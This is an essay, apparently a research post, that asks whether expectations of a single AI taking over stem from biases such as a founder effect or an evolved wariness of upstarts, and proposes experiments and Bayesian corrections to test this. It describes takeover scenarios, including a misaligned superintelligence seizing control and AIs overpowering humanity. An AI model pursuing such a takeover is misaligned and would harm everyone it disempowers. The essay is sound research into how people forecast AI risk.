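A field of research can inherit its founders' assumptions, much as a population started by a few individuals inherits their peculiarities, useful or not, which biologists call a *founder effect*. Calamity Theory's *Endgame Philosophy* calls Bostrom's 2002 paper foundational, and three of its scenarios end with one actor in control. In one, a computer copy of a human mind makes itself smarter until it far surpasses everyone else. In another, a badly programmed superintelligence takes over and pursues the wrong goals. In the third, a small group controls the first superintelligence and uses it to rule the world. Yudkowsky, who argued for local takeoff, had a similar influence, and even his critics at Mechanize describe him as the central figure of the community that fears AI.

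Later writers could adopt the conclusion without checking the arguments. Beren observes that some scenarios justify the single AI by appealing to FOOM, while many just assume it. Writers who have a different scenario in mind may need to present it as a departure from the usual one. For example, Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* uses the phrase "a different possibility" to introduce the idea that AIs no smarter than people could defeat us by quickly matching our population and resources.

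But the founders also wrote about futures without a single winner. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom describes a race to colonise space in which selection favours whoever puts all their resources into further expansion, and he warns that evolution could erode humanity's core values. That is close to the future Beren described 24 years later. Readers of the paper had both kinds of scenario to choose from, so a founder effect doesn't explain why the single winner caught on. That scenario may have had better arguments or made a better story, and an evolved alertness to upstarts could also have helped.

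If a founder effect explains the expectation, it should be common among people who have read these authors and rare among others, and it should weaken as newer scenarios spread. Support for the single-AI scenario fell among researchers in the 2020 survey, which fits this explanation, although they may have had other reasons. If an evolved disposition produces the expectation, people who have read nothing about AI should also have it.

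### Studying the worst case

Some researchers may write about a single-agent takeover without expecting one. Suppose an analyst sees a 2% chance that an AI will take over and kill all eight billion people, and a 20% chance of an AI accident that kills 100 million. The expected number of deaths is 160 million from the takeover and 20 million from the accident. If she divides her time in proportion to expected deaths, she will spend eight times as long on the takeover, although she thinks the accident is ten times as likely.

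Bostrom reasoned in a similar way about existential disasters in general. He thought it would be misguided to put their probability below 25%, but said that even a 1% chance would deserve serious attention because so much is at stake. Calamity Theory objects that his definition of existential risk is too narrow because it excludes disasters that cause mass suffering but that humanity survives. A critic writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies complains that he concentrates on the worst consequences, when a disaster is much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it. Bostrom could agree that this is more likely without changing his priorities.

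A single adversary is also a demanding test for a safety plan. If one AI has overwhelming power and no rivals, defenders can't use other AIs against it, so a plan that works in this case may also work against several AIs that disagree. But such a plan could be useless against a slow erosion of human control, where there may be no adversary to defeat.

If researchers concentrate on the single AI because it is the worst case, they should write about it more than their own probabilities would suggest. The 2020 survey fits this pattern, since the typical respondent did not favour the single-AI scenario, although critics describe a field preoccupied with it. Upstart vigilance, by contrast, should raise the probability researchers assign to that scenario. Readers outside the field mostly see what researchers write, not their probabilities. Someone who reads 50 articles about one rogue AI and two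 about gradual erosion could reasonably infer that experts think the rogue AI is much more likely, even if few do.

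## What a bias would prove, and how to test for one

Even if researchers showed that an evolved alertness to upstarts makes people expect a single AI to take over, that would not show that no such takeover will happen. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) parodies the inference that a belief is false because evolution produced it. The April Fools' paper gives seven mock arguments that no machine can ever be larger than a person. In one of them, large members of a tribe could bully our ancestors and steal their mates, so evolution made people watchful for very large things. Belief in large machines therefore comes from evolution and not from evidence, and "we can safely assume this belief to be false". But cargo ships are larger than people, so the belief is true even if evolution produced it.

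The *genetic fallacy* is the mistake of treating the cause of a belief as if it settled whether the belief is true. Vinding avoids this mistake, but he thinks the biases justify somewhat more scepticism, so we need to know when the cause of a belief is a reason to doubt it.

### When the cause of a belief matters

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, discusses a suggestion that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if the diagnosis is right, we would still have to find flaws in Marx's reasons before rejecting his ideas. But the cause of a belief sometimes does matter. If a woman decides what to believe by tossing a coin, her belief is unjustified, and she should give it up once she realises where it came from.

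Kahane calls a process *off track* if it does not track the truth. A *debunking argument* then needs two premises:

- *Causal premise*: a certain process explains why someone holds a belief.
- *Epistemic premise*: that process is off track.

If both are true, the person's belief is unjustified, though it may still be true, just as a guess made by flipping a coin is sometimes right. The argument also gives her no reason to believe the opposite.

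The causal premise is hard to establish because a process that doesn't track the truth must explain the belief so fully that it leaves no room for processes that do. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, which is no reason to doubt relativity. Similarly, alertness to upstarts might only have drawn someone's attention to AI before she read the arguments and found them convincing. Or she might have expected a takeover first and looked for reasons later. Kahane accepts that good reasons found later can justify a belief, unless the original bias also distorted the person's judgment of those reasons. We can't tell which of these happened just because she finds the subject gripping.

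The epistemic premise is also harder to defend here than in Kahane's own examples, which are about moral beliefs. Evolution rewards survival and reproduction, and it is unclear why that should lead people to moral truths. But a person who is wrong about tigers may get eaten, so evolution has some tendency to make beliefs about tigers accurate. Similarly, a sense of who was about to seize power would have been of little use to a forager if it had been no more accurate than chance. To debunk the expectation of an AI takeover, one therefore has to show both that the disposition evolved and that it misleads people when they apply it to machines, perhaps because machines don't give the cues it evolved to detect.

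### Who has to prove what

In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova distinguishes two principles a debunker might rely on. Under *No Good*, you cannot rationally keep a belief if you have no good reason to think it is true. Under *Good*, you cannot rationally keep a belief if you have good reason to think it is mistaken. Under both, a good reason must be independent of the belief in question.

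She rejects No Good because it would undermine almost everything we believe. We can check our eyes against our ears, but we can't show that our senses as a whole are reliable without relying on them. So a debunker must provide evidence of error. It isn't enough to point out that people who expect a single takeover can't prove their minds are free of upstart vigilance. Nobody could prove that, and people who expect a multipolar outcome can't prove their minds are free of other biases.

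Vavova thinks a debunker in ethics cannot show that our evolved moral beliefs differ from the moral truth, because that requires knowing something about the moral truth, and the debunker's argument has put all our moral beliefs in doubt. The upstart-vigilance hypothesis avoids this difficulty because it casts doubt on only one kind of forecast. Its defenders can still use economics, history and computer science, as Vinding does when he argues that innovation is spread across many people.

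Heylighen (2026) makes another direct argument in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, similar to Di Paolo's point about survival. He thinks a language model has no drive for dominance of its own, because it does not have to keep itself alive and gets its goals from its users' prompts.

These direct arguments can supply the evidence of error that the debunker needs only if they are good. But if they are good, they already give us reason to doubt a takeover, and we hardly need to mention the bias. The bias gives us a further reason for doubt only if we can show that it misleads people on questions whose answers we already know.

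Even then, people would not have to give up their forecasts. Vavova argues in a later paper, *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, that either we have no reason to worry about our moral beliefs or we do but can correct ourselves. Forecasts should be easier to correct than moral beliefs, because if we know roughly how large a bias is, we can calculate how much to adjust for it.

### How much to discount an expectation

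Let *T* mean that a single-agent takeover is coming, and let *E* mean that people expect one. By Bayes' theorem,

odds of *T* after learning *E* = odds of *T* before × P(*E* if *T*) ÷ P(*E* if not *T*).

Suppose the probability that people would expect a takeover by a single agent is 0.9 if one is coming and 0.3 if it is not. The fact that they expect one should then multiply the odds of it by 3. Someone who starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, should move to odds of 3 to 9, which is 25%.

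Now suppose that upstart vigilance raises people's chance of expecting a takeover when none is coming from 0.3 to 0.8. Their expectation then multiplies the odds of a takeover by only 1.125, which raises its probability from 10% to about 11%. If the bias raised the 0.3 to 0.9, people would be equally likely to expect a takeover whether or not one was coming. Their expectation would then be off track in Kahane's sense, and the probability would stay at 10%.

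Discovering the bias therefore removes support we thought we had. It doesn't push the probability below 10% unless people are less likely to expect a takeover when one is coming. The 10% must not rest even partly on people's expectations, or we would have to discount it too.

The bias would also make agreement weaker evidence. Kahane discusses Derek Parfit's example of our attitudes to time, such as preferring a pain in the past to a smaller one in the future. Parfit thought that an evolutionary explanation leaves open whether such an attitude is justified, but that we can no longer defend it by pointing out that everyone shares it, since everyone would share it whether or not it was justified. Similarly, if upstart vigilance made nearly everyone picture a single AI taking over, the popularity of that picture would be weak evidence that it is accurate.

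These discounts apply when we use people's expectations as evidence. If we assess an argument directly, we should discount it only by as much as the bias distorts our assessment. For example, under hyperbolic growth, a project four months ahead of its rival would be 18 times as capable one week before reaching the limit. Anyone can check this arithmetic, and a fear of tyrants doesn't change the result, but the fear might make someone too ready to accept that growth will be hyperbolic. Suppose she thinks the whole argument multiplies the odds of takeover by 3, and experiments show that people like her inflate this factor by 20%. The corrected factor is 2.5, so her probability should rise from 10% to about 22% instead of 25%.

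A proven bias would therefore matter most to people who rely on what others seem to believe. It would matter less to someone who has studied the arguments, because they should have given little extra weight anyway to the expectations of others who had read the same ones.

### Biases toward doubt

People can easily notice their opponents' biases and overlook their own. Ballantyne (2015) uses the term *debunking reasoning* for attributing biases to people who disagree with us so that their disagreement doesn't reduce our confidence. This is sometimes reasonable, but Kahane points out that debunking arguments can apply to both sides of a dispute.

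*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky 2006, draft of a 2008 book chapter) describes several errors that could make people underestimate a catastrophe. One comes from research on floods, which found that people on flood plains tend to treat the floods they have recently experienced as the worst they need to worry about. Dams and levees prevent the small floods, so people take fewer precautions, and the average yearly damage goes up. The tendency to assume that things will go on much as before is often called *normalcy bias*. People could make the same mistake with AI by treating the worst incident so far as the worst that can happen.

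Other people's calm can also mislead us. In an experiment by Latané and Darley, smoke entered a room where participants were sitting. Of the participants who were alone, 75% left to report it. When three participants were in the room together, someone reported it only 38% of the time. When a participant sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, 10% of participants reported it. An engineer who privately worries about AI may likewise see nobody else in the office reacting and decide that there is nothing to worry about.

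Neither error affects how likely a single-agent takeover seems compared with other AI catastrophes. Someone who assumes things will go on as before will also dismiss a slow loss of control to many systems.

A tendency to dismiss what sounds like fiction would work against both upstart vigilance and good-story bias. Yudkowsky observed that people who would be horrified by a plan to destroy Paris can discuss human extinction calmly, as though it belonged to a "separate magisterium" of myths and films. He admits that his evidence is only anecdotal. But if he is right, the effect may be strongest for the single rogue machine, because famous films have used that plot and hardly any are about gradual disempowerment. Researchers who don't want to sound as if they are describing a film may play down the rogue machine and talk about gradual disempowerment instead.

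Research on how people combine probabilities suggests they could err in either direction. People tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. If seven independent events each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is about 52%. A single agent could gain control through a local takeoff, a coup or a slow victory over its rivals, so someone who finds each route unlikely may underestimate the overall chance.

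But people can also find a detailed story more probable than a vague one. At a forecasting congress, one group of professional analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen and that Russia would also invade Poland. The second group gave a higher figure, although two events together can't be more probable than one of them alone. The same error would make a vivid story about one AI seem too likely. It could also make people feel too safe if they saw a detailed list of safeguards that all had to work.

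A person's job may affect which errors they are most prone to. Woocher (2008) reviewed research on early warning and concluded that analysts tend to overestimate risks, while policymakers tend to resist paying for prevention. If that applies to AI, safety researchers and ministers could both be biased, in opposite directions.

We should therefore discount doubt about a takeover in the same way as belief in one. In the earlier example, the chance that someone doesn't expect a takeover is 0.1 if one is coming and 0.7 if it isn't. Learning that someone doesn't expect one should then lower our probability of a takeover from 10% to about 1.6%. But suppose a habit of dismissing anything that sounds like fiction lowers the chance of expecting a real takeover from 0.9 to 0.4. The chance of not expecting it rises to 0.6, close to the 0.7 that applies when no takeover is coming, so our probability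 falls only from 10% to about 9%.

We can't tell which side has the larger error by listing biases. Yudkowsky warns that any true idea that makes us uncomfortable will resemble some psychological error, and advises critics to find the factual mistakes first. He gives the example of a writer who seemed to think that a slow rise in machine intelligence was a more mature idea than a sudden one, and replies that "no amount of psychologizing can tell you the exact slope of that curve". This advice helps Yudkowsky's own case, since he has long argued for local takeoff, but it is sound, and it applies equally to his explanations of why others are not worried.

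### What to measure

Nobody appears to have published a test of the upstart-vigilance hypothesis or a reply to Vinding's essay. Asking people whether a fear of tyrants influenced them would not work, because people can be influenced without recognizing it. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel stop at 15 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' member countries were African. The median guess was 25 among those who saw 15 and 45 among those who saw 65. In similar experiments, people usually denied that the irrelevant information had affected them.

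A better method is to change the facts and see whether people's expectations change with them. Participants could read about imaginary worlds in which several AI projects compete. In some worlds, the leader's head start and growth rate would let it overpower everyone else, and in others they would not. The share of participants who expect a single winner in each kind of world would roughly correspond to the 0.9 and 0.3 in the example. Shares of 90% and 80% would suggest that the expectation hardly depends on the facts, while with shares of 90% and 10% it would be hard to argue that people ignore them. Real forecasts are much harder, though, because forecasters don't know the growth rate.

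To find out whether agency causes the errors, researchers could compare AI with something that has no agency, such as bacteria. Suppose ten AI projects all triple their computing power every year, and the leader starts with three times as much as each of the other nine. The leader starts with a quarter of the total and always keeps that share. The same is true of ten strains of bacteria that triple every hour, if one starts three times as large as each of the others. Participants who expect the leader to end up with more than half are wrong in both cases. If they make this mistake more often about AI, they are responding to something other than the numbers, possibly alertness to upstarts. If they make it equally often about bacteria, they probably just misunderstand exponential growth.

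The test with bacteria would not show whether people expect a single agent, rather than several, to take control. To test that, researchers need to vary the number of AIs. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) did this when it randomly assigned participants to a discussion with one, three or five AI agents to see how much the agents influenced their opinions. A test of the hypothesis could describe one AI, a thousand AIs acting together, or a thousand with conflicting aims. The combined power and possible harm should be the same in each description, because otherwise people might simply expect the stronger side to win. Researchers should also ask separately about the chance of an attempt and the chance of success, in case people overestimate the first and underestimate the second.

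Such an experiment would need many participants. Pauketat and colleagues used 2,702 people in four experiments that varied the description of an AI. Researchers comparing two descriptions would need about 175 people for each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, and about 700 for each if the difference were half as large.

Researchers should also ask people for probabilities, because a questionnaire about threat or fear could show a difference even when people's forecasts are the same. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) offers a questionnaire about how threatening AI seems, and distinguishes threat from fear, which people feel when a threat seems serious and they doubt they can cope with it. A single all-powerful AI might frighten people more because they imagine that resistance would be hopeless, even if they think such an AI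 is very unlikely to exist.

If the hypothesis is right, people who are especially sensitive to dominance should assign higher probabilities to a single-agent takeover. Researchers could measure this sensitivity with questions about everyday life, such as how much a boastful new colleague bothers someone, and collect the forecasts on another day. They would have to check that these people do not assign higher probabilities to every kind of disaster. Political views could also produce the correlation, since a person who distrusts powerful men may distrust the heads of AI companies for good reasons.

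The main explanations make different predictions:

| Comparison | Upstart vigilance | Western individualism | Fiction | Good arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI or an equally strong, united group | One AI seems likelier to win | One AI seems likelier to win, mainly to Westerners | Depends on which stories people know | Little difference |
| AI projects or bacteria with the same growth | More errors about AI | More errors about AI, mainly among Westerners | More errors about AI | Few errors about either |
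| People more or less sensitive to dominance | Sensitive people expect a single AI more often | Little difference | Little difference | Little difference |
| The West or East Asia | Little difference | More common in the West | Follows local stories | Follows which arguments people have met |
| A short or long lead for the top project | Little difference | Little difference | Little difference | Large difference |

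These predictions assume that each explanation works alone. But a person may have read a good argument, watched *The Terminator* and inherited a vigilance toward upstarts, so researchers should estimate how much each contributes. They should ask participants which stories and arguments about AI they know, and compare people with similar backgrounds. Randomly giving some participants an argument to read would be better, because people who choose to read about AI takeovers probably differ from those who don't. Adjusting for films could hide part of the effect of upstart vigilance, so researchers should report results with and without this adjustment.

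None of these experiments would tell us how far people's forecasts about AI are from the truth, because we don't know what will happen. Researchers could get closer by using real contests that are already over. They could describe a young industry with eight competing firms, or a country with several rival generals, leave out the names, and ask how likely one of them is to end up in control. They could then compare people's forecasts with how often a single winner emerged, using a few hundred cases chosen without regard to how they ended. If people said 40% and the true figure was 15%, that would be the independent evidence of error that Vavova demands. If people were about right, they might still be wrong about AI, but the debunker would have to explain why a bias that evolved for dealing with ambitious humans affects only their forecasts about machines.
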